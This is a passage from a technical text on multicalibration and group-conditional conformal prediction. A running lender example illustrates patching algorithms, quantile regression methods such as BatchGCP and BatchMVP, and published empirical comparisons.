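The same algorithm works for a bounded numerical outcome, such as the amount repaid, but it can fail for the variance of that outcome, as Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*. Suppose half of all borrowers always repay $1,000 and the other half always repay $2,000. The variance within each half is zero, so a model calibrated for both halves must predict zero for everyone. But repayments across all borrowers have a standard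 deviation of $500, so no model that predicts only the variance can be calibrated both for each half and for everyone. Predicting the mean as well solves the problem because the two halves then get different predictions.

### Multiaccuracy by one regression

A single least-squares regression can achieve multiaccuracy without a long sequence of patches. *Uncertain*, a draft textbook by Aaron Roth, starts with patches that each add the same constant to every prediction in a group. The order of these additions doesn't matter, so the final model is the original one plus a total shift for each group. The regression finds the best shifts directly and makes the average error in every group exactly zero on the calibration data.

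For example, suppose the model predicts 10 too few defaults among 500 self-employed borrowers and 30 too few among 1,000 borrowers under 30, and 100 borrowers are in both groups. Correcting each group separately would add 2 percentage points for the self-employed and 3 for the under-30s. Applying both corrections would add 13 defaults among the self-employed instead of 10, because the 100 borrowers in both groups would also get the 3-point increase. The regression instead adds 1.43 points for being self-employed and 2.86 points for being under 30. This adds 500 × 0.0143 + 100 × 0.0286 ≈ 10 defaults among the self-employed and, by the same calculation, 30 among the under-30s.

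Detommaso and colleagues use logistic regression instead, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Neither version can correct the errors in the table above, because the group averages there are already right. Those errors require patches that depend on the predicted value.

### From binning to patching, and the risk of overfitting

If the only group in the list is everyone, the cells are ordinary bins. Each patch replaces a bin's prediction with the average outcome in that bin, and one pass is enough because bins don't overlap. Histogram binning with equal-width bins is thus the simplest case of the patching algorithm, except that the patching algorithm can leave some bins uncorrected because of its tolerance η.

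The guarantee for binning does not apply with overlapping groups, because it requires bins chosen without looking at the labels, and after the first patch the cells depend on the labels. For example, the ten young borrowers in the third patch form a cell only because the defaults in the sample led to the first patch.

The lender's tolerance η is also too small for its data. Even if a prediction v is exactly right, chance makes share × gap² about v(1 − v)/n on average, whatever the size of the cell. For a prediction of 30% and 5,000 loans, this is 0.000042, which is above η. The product for the first patch was 4.7 times as large, equivalent to a gap of 2.2 standard errors. That is some evidence of a real error, but not much, because the cell was the worst of many. The product for the third patch was smaller than chance would produce on average. Patching a cell whose prediction was already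 right raises the squared error on future loans by about as much as it lowers it on the calibration loans.

The safest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every round, so that each cell is fixed before its labels are seen. But splitting the 5,000 loans across just three rounds would leave about 17 in the cell that had 50.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample and add random noise to the answers computed from it. In each round, the algorithm submits its current prediction for a cell. If the prediction is close to the observed average, the algorithm receives only confirmation that it is close enough. Otherwise it receives a noisy estimate of the average. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any single person's influence on a published statistic. It works here because the answers reveal almost nothing about individual cases, so the algorithm cannot fit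 its later patches to their peculiarities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for cells with 1% of the cases and gaps of 5 points, the required sample is about 900 times smaller than with fresh samples, but still far larger than the lender's.

We can bound the error directly, without fresh samples or noise, by counting the models that the algorithm could have produced and requiring the estimates to be accurate for all of them at once. With three groups and 201 grid values, there are about 121,000 possible patches, one for each combination of group, old value and new value. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error margin 2.2 times as wide as for cells fixed in advance if the algorithm is limited to three patches, and 11 times as wide if it is limited to 100. Reusing the sample is therefore much less risky if the algorithm stops early.

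When the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, multicalibration necessarily takes more cases than calibration alone. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) puts the number needed at about 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for calibration alone.

Detommaso and colleagues reduce overfitting in practice with three changes to the basic algorithm:

- Each patch covers all members of a group whose predictions are above or below some value, so its estimate uses more cases.
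- The patch fits a curve like Platt scaling to those cases instead of adding a constant.
- The algorithm stops when the squared error on a separate validation set no longer falls, or when the worst cell is too small.

### Models that are already well calibrated

Since patches lower squared error, correcting a model for many groups need not make it less accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the correction makes the model more complex but can only decrease its expected loss. This is true when the cell averages are known, but an overfitted patch can increase the loss on new cases.

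The same identity suggests that good training may make patches unnecessary. Patching a cell whose product is above η would lower the squared error by that product. So if no simple patch can lower a model's error by more than η, the model already meets the stopping rule. A flexible model trained on plenty of data may come close to this without anyone aiming for it.

Hansen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on five tabular, two image and two text data sets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, on models ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They judged each model by the calibration error in its worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE.

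Their comparison took into account that holding out calibration data leaves less for training. According to a conference poster by Hansen, Devic and colleagues, the uncorrected models were also trained on the calibration cases. A lender could likewise use its 5,000 loans to train a better model instead of correcting the one it has.

The correction did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks on tabular data, which included the set of 30,000 credit-card customers that Gupta and Ramdas used. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. The correction helped some models that were initially poorly calibrated, as well as large image and language models, for which more data was available. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which ignore groups, sometimes did nearly as well.

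The multicalibration algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, such as the tolerance and the grid. Hansen and colleagues had to search over many combinations to avoid overfitting. A lender with a small calibration set would have few cases left for such a search.

### Large-scale use at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta runs on hundreds of models, producing more than a million predictions per second. The user names only the features that matter, such as age and country, and doesn't have to list the groups, which many of Meta's engineers found hard to do.

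MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to correct the model, and gives them the model's current prediction as an extra feature. A tree can then split on both age and predicted risk, so its branches resemble the cells of the patching algorithm. Changing the predictions may introduce new errors, so MCGrad trains another series of trees on the new predictions. It stops when the loss on a validation set no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original model.

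MCGrad also avoids splitting off small branches. By default, v(1 − v) must add up to at least 20 over the cases in a branch, which takes about 95 cases predicted at 30% or 2,000 predicted at 1%. The sum for the lender's 50 self-employed borrowers is only 10.5, so MCGrad would not isolate them.

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public data sets, starting from a logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in this measure, first for many automatically generated groups and then for a few named ones.

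| Method | Reduction, generated groups | Reduction, named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Trees with a list of groups | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original patching algorithm | 1% | 36% |

The patching algorithm and the trees given a list of groups were corrected only for the groups they were given, and their advantage largely disappeared on other groups. The number of rounds also mattered. MCGrad used between 20 and 35 rounds on four of the 11 data sets, and limiting it to a single round more than doubled the measure on six of the 11.

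The amount of data also mattered. MCGrad reduced the measure by 93% on 3.2 million census records, but by only 4% on the 30,000 credit-card customers and 3% on 11,000 patients in a medical survey. With 5,000 loans, the lender would probably see little reduction.

In live trials at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another 120 models, it improved log loss (a measure of overall accuracy that heavily penalises confident mistakes) in 89% of cases and ECE in 86%. The median reduction was 1.4% for log loss and 54% for ECE.

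Tax and colleagues conclude that multicalibration improves real models and that isotonic regression is no substitute, contrary to what Hansen and colleagues found. Two differences help reconcile these results. A logistic regression cannot learn most interactions between features, so it leaves more errors for the trees to correct than a neural network would. Hansen and colleagues also gave their uncorrected models the extra data, while the live trials lacked this control.

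Part of the gain at Meta also comes from better prediction in general. On 24 of the 27 models, MCGrad improved the ranking of cases by risk, which Platt scaling cannot change. The results from live models cover accuracy, ranking and overall calibration, but not calibration within groups, so they are good evidence that the method is useful but weaker evidence that it protects particular groups.

MCGrad raised the ECE by at least 7.6% in a tenth of the 120 models, and by at least 26% in a tenth of the 65 models in a second test. Tax and colleagues examined some of these failures and attributed most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test cases from clearly different populations. A validation set drawn from the training population cannot reveal such a difference.

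### Confidence scores for language models

A language model's confidence scores can be calibrated on average even if they are too high for questions about academic citations and too low for questions about state capitals. Groups are less obvious for questions than for borrowers, because a question has no recorded age or occupation. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering similar questions, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

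They tested four open models of the time on six sets of questions. The initial confidence score was the probability that a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The table shows the average squared error of the scores on three of the sets: MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and TriviaQA.

| Correction | MMLU | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
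|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.476 | 0.280 |
| Histogram binning | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| One curve for all questions | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| One shift per group | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Basic patching | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.208 |
| Patching with the three changes | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.197 |

Basic patching did worse than histogram binning on all six sets, which Detommaso and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The three changes removed this disadvantage, but most of the improvement over the raw scores did not require groups.

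Calibration within subjects followed a similar pattern. For ethics questions in MMLU, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 42 points before correction, 27 after histogram binning and 14 after the improved patching. Fitting a single curve to all questions reduced it to 15. The raw scores were so badly calibrated that a general correction fixed most of the error in each subject. Groups would matter more for a model that is overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others.

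Such differences occur between languages, for example. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that Llama 3, trained mainly on English, is well calibrated in English but not in other languages, while Aya, designed to be multilingual, is overconfident in all of them. The paper's remedy takes confidence scores from the model's intermediate layers, where they are better calibrated, instead of adjusting the final probabilities. One version chooses the layers separately for each language.

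## Coverage in overlapping groups by one quantile regression

A least-squares regression with one constant per group makes a model's average prediction right in every group, even when the groups overlap. A similar quantile regression on non-conformity scores gives prediction sets the right coverage in every group. It avoids the excess coverage caused by giving each borrower the largest threshold among their groups.

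### From averages to quantiles

Suppose the threshold can differ between cases, and let f(x) now stand for the threshold of a case with features x. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below f(x). It therefore contains the true label exactly when the case's own score S is at or below f(x), and coverage of 1 − α in a group G means that

P(S ≤ f(X) | X ∈ G) = 1 − α.

Multiaccuracy requires predictions to match the average outcome in each group. Here the thresholds must instead match a quantile, so that a share 1 − α of each group's scores lie at or below them. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) call this quantile multiaccuracy in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* and achieve it by replacing squared error with pinball loss.

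Minimising squared error gives an average, and minimising pinball loss gives a quantile. For a score s and a threshold t, the pinball loss is (1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) otherwise. With α = 0.1, each dollar of error above the threshold adds 90 cents to the loss, and each dollar by which the error falls below the threshold adds 10 cents. At a threshold of $640, a borrower with an error of $1,000 adds $324 to the loss, and one with an error of $100 adds $54.

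The lender's single threshold shows why the minimiser is a quantile. About 4,500 of the 5,000 loans have errors at or below $640, and 500 have larger errors. Raising the threshold by a dollar would add 10 cents to the loss for each of the 4,500 loans and subtract 90 cents for each of the 500. Both amounts come to $450, so the loss is at its minimum.

Among the 500 self-employed borrowers, however, a threshold of $640 covers only 400. Raising it by a dollar for this group would cost $40 and save $90. The lender can therefore keep lowering the total loss by raising the threshold for the self-employed alone, until the intervals cover 450 of the 500.

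### One constant per group

Jung and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called BatchGCP, for "batch group-conditional predictor". It starts from any threshold function f₀(x), which can simply be zero, and adds a constant λ for each group:

f(x) = f₀(x) + the sum of λ_G over all groups G that contain x.

BatchGCP chooses the constants that minimise the average pinball loss. The loss is convex in the constants, so standard software finds the minimum quickly.

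Coverage follows from the first-order condition. A small change in λ_G shifts the thresholds of everyone in G and of nobody else. If the scores are continuous, the derivative of the average loss with respect to λ_G is

P(X ∈ G) × [P(S ≤ f(X) | X ∈ G) − (1 − α)].

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every group, so coverage is exactly 1 − α in each. The groups can overlap, because each constant has its own condition and the minimum satisfies all of them.

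Suppose the lender lists three groups (everyone, borrowers under 30 and the self-employed) and self-employment is the only characteristic that affects the size of the errors. Starting from a threshold of zero, the regression adds $620 for everyone, another $200 for the self-employed and nothing for borrowers under 30. The self-employed get a threshold of $820. All others get $620, instead of the $640 they would get under the largest-threshold rule.

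If each borrower belonged to exactly one group, the minimisation would split into a separate problem for each group, and each constant would be an ordinary quantile of that group's scores.

### Fitting the constants to a finite sample

BatchGCP's exact guarantee assumes that the algorithm minimises the loss over the true data distribution. The lender doesn't know that distribution, so it can only minimise the loss over its 5,000 loans.

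On those loans, coverage is still almost exact. With continuous scores, the number of scores that exactly equal their fitted thresholds is at most the number of constants, and only those scores can move coverage away from its target. With three constants, the intervals cover between 450 and 453 of the 500 self-employed borrowers in the calibration set. Coverage of new borrowers tends to be lower, because the lender fitted the constants to the calibration set. The same happens with a single threshold if the lender bases its position on n instead of n + 1.

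Jung and colleagues also prove a calibration-set guarantee for finite samples. Its bound on the coverage error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. For 5,000 loans and three groups, the explicit bound is above 100 percentage points. The proof first shows that the fitted constants nearly minimize the population loss. It then shows that a large coverage error in any group would leave room to lower that loss further.

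That second step requires assuming that the scores don't bunch together in a narrow range. If a tenth of all errors lay between $640.00 and $640.01, moving the threshold by one cent could change coverage by 10 points while hardly changing the loss. Adding random noise to the scores prevents bunching, but the bound weakens as the lender adds less noise.

Another remedy is to add a second calibration step. Duchi describes methods that fit a variable threshold f(x), then add a single constant calibrated in the usual conformal way. If the second step uses fresh cases, this restores the marginal coverage guarantee. It doesn't guarantee coverage in each group, because the constant shifts every threshold by the same amount. If the regression left coverage at 88% among the self-employed and 90.2% among everyone else, overall coverage would already be 90%, so the second step would change almost nothing.

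### Including the new case in the regression

Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage in every group from finite data by including the new case in the regression. For a new borrower, the procedure is:

1. Choose a candidate value for the new borrower's score and add it to the n calibration scores.
2. Minimise the pinball loss over all n + 1 cases, with one constant per group.
3. Accept the candidate value if it is at or below the threshold that this regression gives the new borrower.

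The prediction set contains every label whose score passes the test. If the only group contains everyone, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction. For example, with ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, the regression returns the tenth smallest of 11 scores. The set then includes every label whose score is at most the largest of the ten calibration scores, which is also the threshold from the split conformal formula.

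The proof gives each of the n + 1 cases a weight. The weight is 1 − α if the case's score is above its threshold, −α if it is below, and a number in between if it equals the threshold. The weights in every group add up to zero by the first-order condition.

Suppose the regression includes 501 self-employed borrowers, counting the new one with their true score. Each miss has a weight of 0.9, and every other borrower has a weight of at least −0.1. With 51 misses, the weights would add up to at least 51 × 0.9 − 450 × 0.1 = 0.9, but they must add up to zero. The group therefore has at most 50 misses, just under a tenth of its members. It also has at least 48, because with continuous scores at most three lie exactly on a threshold, and these can replace at most three misses in bringing the sum to zero.

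The regression treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the new borrower is equally likely to be any of them. Averaging over the draw of the data turns the limits on the share of misses into limits on coverage. If d is the number of constants in the regression, then for every group

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + d / ((n + 1) P(X ∈ G)).

With the lender's three groups, coverage among the self-employed is between 90% and 90.6%, since 3/(5,001 × 0.1) is 0.006. Among borrowers under 30, it is at most 90.3%. The lower limit holds for every distribution, but the upper limit requires continuous scores. Both limits apply to coverage averaged over calibration sets, as does the guarantee of split conformal prediction.

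A randomised version closes the gap between the two limits. The lender draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α, and accepts a candidate score if the new borrower's weight is below U. The probability of acceptance is 1 − α minus the weight. Because the weights in each group average zero, the true score is accepted with average probability exactly 1 − α in every group, even if scores tie. But two people with identical applications can get intervals of different widths.

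### The cost of refitting

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the new borrower's weight never falls as the candidate score rises, so the test accepts every score below a single cutoff. A binary search can find this cutoff without running a new regression for every candidate score. For regressions with a fixed number of constants, they also give a faster method that fits the calibration cases once and then updates the fit for each new case.

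The full procedure can still take much longer than the plain regression, which computes a new borrower's threshold with only a few additions. In an experiment with five groups, Duchi found that the full procedure took about ten times as long as fitting the plain regression and predicting with it. Excluding the initial fit, which the lender does only once, it took 2,000 to 4,000 times as long.

With few groups, the lender can avoid nearly all of this computation. The cutoff depends on the new borrower only through the groups they belong to, so everyone with the same memberships has the same cutoff. The lender's three groups allow four combinations, so the lender can compute all four cutoffs in advance. Eight groups would require at most 256. This doesn't work if the regression includes numerical features such as income, because applicants in the same groups can then have different cutoffs.

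### Coverage when the mix of cases changes

Gibbs and colleagues describe coverage within groups as a special case of a more general requirement. Given a nonnegative weight function w(x), coverage must be at least 1 − α in a population where the frequency of each kind of case has been changed in proportion to w(x).

A weight that is the same for everyone gives marginal coverage. A weight of 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else gives coverage within that group. Exact coverage under every possible weight function would mean coverage at every feature value, which no useful distribution-free method can guarantee. The choice of weight functions therefore determines how far the guarantee goes beyond marginal coverage.

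The regression that includes the new case guarantees coverage under every non-negative weight function that its terms can produce. Suppose the share of self-employed people among the lender's applicants doubles from 10% to 20%. The weight is then 2 for the self-employed and 0.89 for everyone else. These weights equal 0.89 for everyone plus 1.11 for the self-employed, so the regression's terms can produce them and coverage stays at 90% or more. The same reasoning applies to people outside a listed group, whose weight is 1 for everyone minus 1 for members. Listing borrowers under 30 therefore also guarantees at least 90% coverage among those aged 30 or over.

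As with the reweighted bins for default risk, this works only if the outcome for a given application behaves as before.

The regression can also include numerical features. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on predictions of violent crime rates, with 650 communities for calibration and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents as terms in the regression. They measured coverage with communities weighted by each percentage in turn, which gives more influence to communities where that percentage is high. Over 200 random splits of the data, their method achieved the 90% target under all four weightings, while split conformal prediction achieved it only for the unweighted average.

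A regression with more terms than cases could pass through every score, and every prediction set would then be infinite. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise complicated threshold functions when they want coverage under a very large class of weightings, such as those that focus on the neighbourhood of any chosen case. The penalty moves coverage away from the target by an amount they can estimate for each weighting from the fitted function. On the crime data, they estimated that coverage was too low for communities with older residents and too high for those with high median incomes.

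### Intersections that nobody lists

No choice of the three constants gives a weight of 1 to self-employed borrowers under 30 and 0 to everyone else, so the guarantee doesn't cover this intersection, even though both groups are on the list. The table shows how coverage can be 90% in all three listed groups but only 80% where two of them overlap. It assumes normal errors whose spread differs between the four combinations.

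| Borrowers | Number | Threshold | Coverage | Threshold needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3,600 | $620 | 89.7% | $625 |
| Under 30 only | 900 | $700 | 91.1% | $675 |
| Self-employed only | 400 | $820 | 92.5% | $760 |
| Both | 100 | $900 | 80.0% | $1,155 |

The intervals cover 820 + 80 = 900 of the 1,000 borrowers under 30, 370 + 80 = 450 of the 500 self-employed, and 4,500 of all 5,000 borrowers. The regression adds $80 for being under 30 and $200 for being self-employed, so the young self-employed must get $620 + $80 + $200 = $900. This is much too small for their errors, perhaps because new businesses run by young people have especially unpredictable incomes.

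Adding the overlap to the list of groups solves the problem. The regression then has four constants for four combinations, so each combination gets its own threshold. The general formula allows coverage of up to 94% in the overlap, but the excess coverage is at most 1 point because the four problems are now separate. With many groups, however, listing every intersection brings back the problem that most crossed cells contain too few loans.

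Unlisted groups may still benefit if they resemble listed ones. Gibbs and colleagues checked this on the crime data with communities in the top half, the top 30% and the top 10% for each racial group's share of residents. Coverage in these communities was better than with split conformal prediction, even though the regression included only the percentages and had no separate terms for the communities. A lender can run the same check on the intersections it worries about and add those with poor coverage to its list, as long as it then calibrates on fresh loans.

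### When the number of groups is large

With many groups, fitting the constants to the calibration set alone can lower coverage considerably. Gibbs and colleagues showed this in a simulation with normally distributed features and a linear model for the outcome. Each feature defined one group, the cases in which it was positive. They fitted separate regressions for the two ends of the interval, aimed for 90% coverage, and repeated the calibration on 100 samples.

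When the number of groups was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration cases (250 or 500 groups for a lender with 5,000 calibration loans), the plain regression's overall coverage fell well short of 90%. Coverage stayed close to 90% when the regression included the new case.

An approximation by Bai and colleagues, which Duchi cites, explains the size of the shortfall. For normally distributed features and α below one half, a plain regression with d constants has marginal coverage of about

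1 − α − (d/n)(½ − α).

If d/n is 0.1, a regression with a 90% coverage target covers about 86% of cases. The shortfall is larger when the lender fits each end of the interval separately. Each regression has a target miss rate of 5% but misses about 9.5% of cases, so coverage falls to 81%. With the lender's three groups and a single threshold, the formula gives a shortfall of only 0.02 percentage points.

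Duchi uses the approximation to correct the target. For d/n = 0.1, the regression needs a target of 94.4% to reach 90% coverage. This correction worked well in a simulation modelled on the one by Gibbs and colleagues, while a simpler one, with a target of 99%, gave somewhat too much coverage. Neither correction has a proof. Duchi considers it an open problem to find one that works for any data and is as fast as the plain method.

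Duchi's theorems are more favourable to the plain regression. They apply to the calibration set actually drawn and show that the coverage error shrinks at the fastest possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound on under-coverage requires no assumption about the distribution of scores, so it does not need the condition on bunched scores that Jung and colleagues used in their earlier proof.

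These theorems are compatible with the simulation. Fitting d constants creates a bias of order d/n, and including the new case in the fit removes it. But any single calibration set also produces chance errors that no method of this kind can avoid, and for the weighting with the worst coverage these are of order √(d/n). For three groups and 5,000 loans, d/n is 0.06% and √(d/n) is 2.4%, so the bias hardly matters. With 500 groups, they are 10% and 32%, so the bias is worth removing even though large chance errors remain.

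Duchi's other experiments are consistent with this. In a simulation with five separate groups, the plain regression had slightly too little coverage within groups when it used 100 calibration cases, even with the corrected target. With 800 cases, the two methods gave similar results. Another experiment used photographs from 100 classes, with 10,000 calibration images and ten numerical features in the regression. Both methods kept coverage near 90% in various subsets that each held a fifth of the test data, while coverage with a single threshold varied much more.

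Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, take a different approach that can handle many more groups. They first build an ordinary conformal predictor for each group, then use a second sample to train a rule that combines these predictors. The training algorithm comes from multi-group learning and searches for a single rule whose miss rate in each group is nearly as low as that of the best available predictor for that group. If each group's own predictor misses 10% of its members, the combined rule's miss rate in each group is at most 10% plus an error term.

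The error term for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the second sample. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from three groups to 300 makes it about 75% larger if the groups don't become smaller. The guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores.

This guarantee limits only misses, so the sets can still be too wide. Even the largest-threshold rule satisfies it. With continuous scores, the regression methods' guarantees also limit excess coverage.

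### Groups that depend on the outcome or are only partly known

The methods so far require the lender to be able to tell from the application which groups a borrower belongs to, which rules out a group such as "borrowers who default". Mondrian conformal prediction can handle groups that depend on the outcome, but only if they don't overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups that both overlap and depend on the outcome. The method is named after Wassily Kandinsky, who painted overlapping circles.

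The regression is the same as in BatchGCP, except that the threshold can depend on the candidate label. Suppose the lender wants prediction sets for default and lists three groups: everyone, the self-employed and borrowers who default. It fits one constant per group to the calibration loans, whose outcomes it knows. For a self-employed applicant, the threshold for "default" is the sum of all three constants, and the threshold for "no default" is the sum of the first two. The set contains each label whose score is at or below that label's threshold. The method can add a little random noise to the scores to break ties.

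The method can also use partial membership. If the application form doesn't ask about self-employment, the lender may still be able to estimate the chance that a borrower with given features and a given outcome is self-employed. If that chance is 30%, the threshold includes 30% of the constant for the self-employed.

This works because the features and the outcome, along with any added noise, determine whether the set contains the true label. Coverage among the self-employed is therefore an average over all borrowers, weighted by their chance of being self-employed, and the first-order condition sets this weighted average to 1 − α. The guarantee assumes these chances are correct, but in practice the lender has to estimate them from loans where it knows who was self-employed.

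Groups that depend on the outcome also protect against some changes that the earlier methods can't handle. If a recession doubles the default rate from 6% to 12%, defaulters get a weight of 2 and all other borrowers a weight of 0.94. Adding a constant for everyone and another for defaulters can produce these weights. Coverage then stays near the target, provided defaulters and other borrowers each have the same mix of applications as before. This condition would fail if the recession caused a new kind of borrower to default.

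Like BatchGCP, the method fits one regression and uses it for every new case. Bairaktari and colleagues prove a calibration-set guarantee with an error of order √(d/n) divided by the group's share of the population. This improves on the n^(−1/4) rate of Jung and colleagues, but the bound still allows a large error with the lender's amount of data. With δ = 0.1, one term of the bound is already 35 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of 5,000 loans. Bairaktari and colleagues also give a version that includes the new case in the regression, as Gibbs and colleagues do. Its average error shrinks in proportion to d/n, but it may need a separate regression for every candidate label.

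One test of the one-regression method used US census data to predict people's incomes without knowing which of up to 31 states they lived in. With 4,000 calibration cases per state, the method's coverage was closer to the target, on average across states, than that of a single threshold or the largest-threshold rule. It also had the smallest gap between the best-covered and worst-covered states, although the gap widened for every method as the number of states grew. The method depended on how well a separate model could guess the state. Guesses based on the predicted and true incomes gave slightly better coverage than guesses based on all the features, but the prediction sets they produced grew as states were added.

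A second test involved detecting toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by which of eight demographic attributes a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. The method had the most accurate coverage on average when there were more than 500 calibration cases per group. With 250 per group, using two thresholds, one for toxic comments and one for the rest, did better. Those two thresholds did not improve with more data, because they ignored differences between demographic groups.

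## Coverage within groups and at every threshold

A lender can give every group 90% coverage without reading any applications. It gives a random 90% of applicants the interval from $0 to $5,000, which contains every possible repayment, and gives the other 10% an empty set. Coverage is then 90% among the self-employed, borrowers under 30 and any other group, but the sets contain no information about anyone's repayment.

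Requiring 90% coverage at each threshold rules this out. The wide intervals, with a threshold of $5,000, cover 100% of the borrowers who get them, and the empty sets, with a threshold below zero, cover none. Assigning less extreme thresholds at random also fails, because a random sample of borrowers has the same distribution of errors as everyone else, so $640 is the only threshold that covers 90% of them. The lender can use different thresholds and still meet the requirement only if they go to groups of borrowers whose errors are distributed differently.

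The requirement also exposes less artificial failures. The quantile regression with one constant for each of the lender's three groups had 90% coverage in all three, but only 80% among self-employed borrowers under 30. Only these borrowers had a threshold of $900, so coverage at that threshold was 80%.

A useless score function can still give the right coverage in every group at a single threshold. Suppose each application's score is a random number between 0 and 1, regardless of the repayment. With a threshold of 0.9, the prediction set then contains every possible repayment for 90% of borrowers and is empty for the rest, so coverage is 90% in every group.

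### Quantile multicalibration

Jung and colleagues use the term full multivalid coverage for coverage that holds in every listed group and at every threshold simultaneously. If f(x) is the threshold of a case with features x, and S is the case's own score, the requirement is

P(S ≤ f(X) | X ∈ G, f(X) = v) = 1 − α

for every group G and every threshold v. This adds to group coverage what multicalibration adds to multiaccuracy. The self-calibrating method of van der Laan and Alaa conditions on a different output of the model. It guarantees coverage among borrowers with the same corrected prediction, such as $3,000, rather than among those with the same threshold.

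With finite data, the requirement can hold only approximately. We can call each combination of a group and a threshold a cell, and the difference between its coverage and 1 − α its gap. The quantile calibration error of a group is the average squared gap over its members:

Q(f, G) = the sum over v of P(f(X) = v | X ∈ G) × gap(G, v)².

The threshold function is quantile multicalibrated within a tolerance η if Q(f, G) ≤ η / P(X ∈ G) for every group G. This allows larger errors in smaller groups, where there is less data to detect them. Multiplying both sides by P(X ∈ G) gives an equivalent condition: the sum of share × gap² over the cells in each group must be at most η, where share is the cell's share of all cases.

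### BatchMVP, step by step

Jung and colleagues' algorithm for this is BatchMVP, short for "batch multivalid predictor". It can start from any thresholds, including those of a quantile regression, and corrects them much as the patching algorithm for probabilities corrects predictions:

1. Round every threshold to a grid of m equally spaced values.
2. In every cell, compute the share of all cases that it contains and the gap between its coverage and 1 − α.
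3. If the products share × gap² add up to at most η in every group, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the cell with the largest product. Move its threshold to the grid value that brings coverage in the cell closest to 1 − α, and return to step 2.

Suppose the lender starts from the four thresholds of its quantile regression. It uses a grid of 1,000 values, $5 apart, and sets η = 0.0001.

| Threshold | Borrowers | Coverage | Share × gap² |
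|---|---|---|---|
| $620 | 3,600 | 89.7% | 0.000006 |
| $700 | 900 | 91.1% | 0.000022 |
| $820 | 400 | 92.5% | 0.000050 |
| $900 | 100 | 80.0% | 0.000200 |

The products for the group containing everyone add up to 0.000278, so the algorithm continues. The worst cell contains the 100 borrowers with a threshold of $900. Their share is 0.02 and their gap is 0.1, so their product is 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002. If their errors are normal, 90% coverage requires a threshold of $1,155, so the patch adds $255. The remaining products add up to 0.000078, and the algorithm stops.

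The lender never listed the young self-employed as a group, but the algorithm found them because their threshold differed from everyone else's. It could also have found them if every borrower had started with the same threshold of $640. If the first patch had then raised the threshold to $820 for all self-employed borrowers, those under 30 with that threshold would have formed their own cell.

The patch improves coverage at one threshold but moves group coverage away from its target. The intervals now cover 90 of the 100 young self-employed instead of 80, so coverage rises from 90% to 92% among all the self-employed and to 91% among borrowers under 30. A second patch could lower the other self-employed borrowers' threshold from $820 to $760, which would bring coverage among all the self-employed back to 90%. But coverage in that cell is only 1.7 standard errors above the target, compared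 with a gap of 3.3 standard errors at $900, so the excess could easily be chance.

### Why each patch makes progress

Each patch to predicted probabilities lowers the squared error, while BatchMVP's patches lower the pinball loss, which is minimised by a quantile. Raising a cell's threshold by a dollar changes the average pinball loss, in dollars, by the cell's coverage minus the target (1 − α). At $900, coverage is 80% and the target is 90%, so the loss falls by 10 cents for each dollar added. The rate shrinks as coverage rises and reaches zero at $1,155. Raising the threshold from $900 to $1,155 lowers the loss by the area between the coverage curve and the 90% line, about $11.60 per borrower in the cell.

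Without an assumption about the scores, this area could be almost zero. If scores bunch together, a tiny shift can close a large gap while hardly changing the loss, so the algorithm could make many such patches without getting measurably closer to the minimum. Bunched scores are also a problem for the quantile regression.

Jung and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution of scores is Lipschitz, meaning that coverage rises by at most ρ for each unit added to the threshold. Closing a gap then takes a shift of at least gap/ρ. The area is smallest when coverage climbs at the maximum rate from the start until it reaches the target, which leaves a triangle with height gap and base gap/ρ. So the loss in the cell falls by at least

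gap² / (2ρ).

In the lender's cell, coverage between $900 and $1,155 rises by at most 0.05 percentage points per dollar, so ρ is 0.0005. The guaranteed reduction is 0.01/0.001 = $10 per borrower, close to the actual $11.60.

This assumption is unnecessary for means, because raising a prediction by one point always moves it one point closer to an average outcome that lies above it. The reduction in squared error is therefore gap² for any distribution. For thresholds, the gap is in percentage points of coverage and the shift is in dollars, and how much a given shift changes coverage depends on the data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses a similar condition, a bounded density, to handle quantiles and means with the same general theory.

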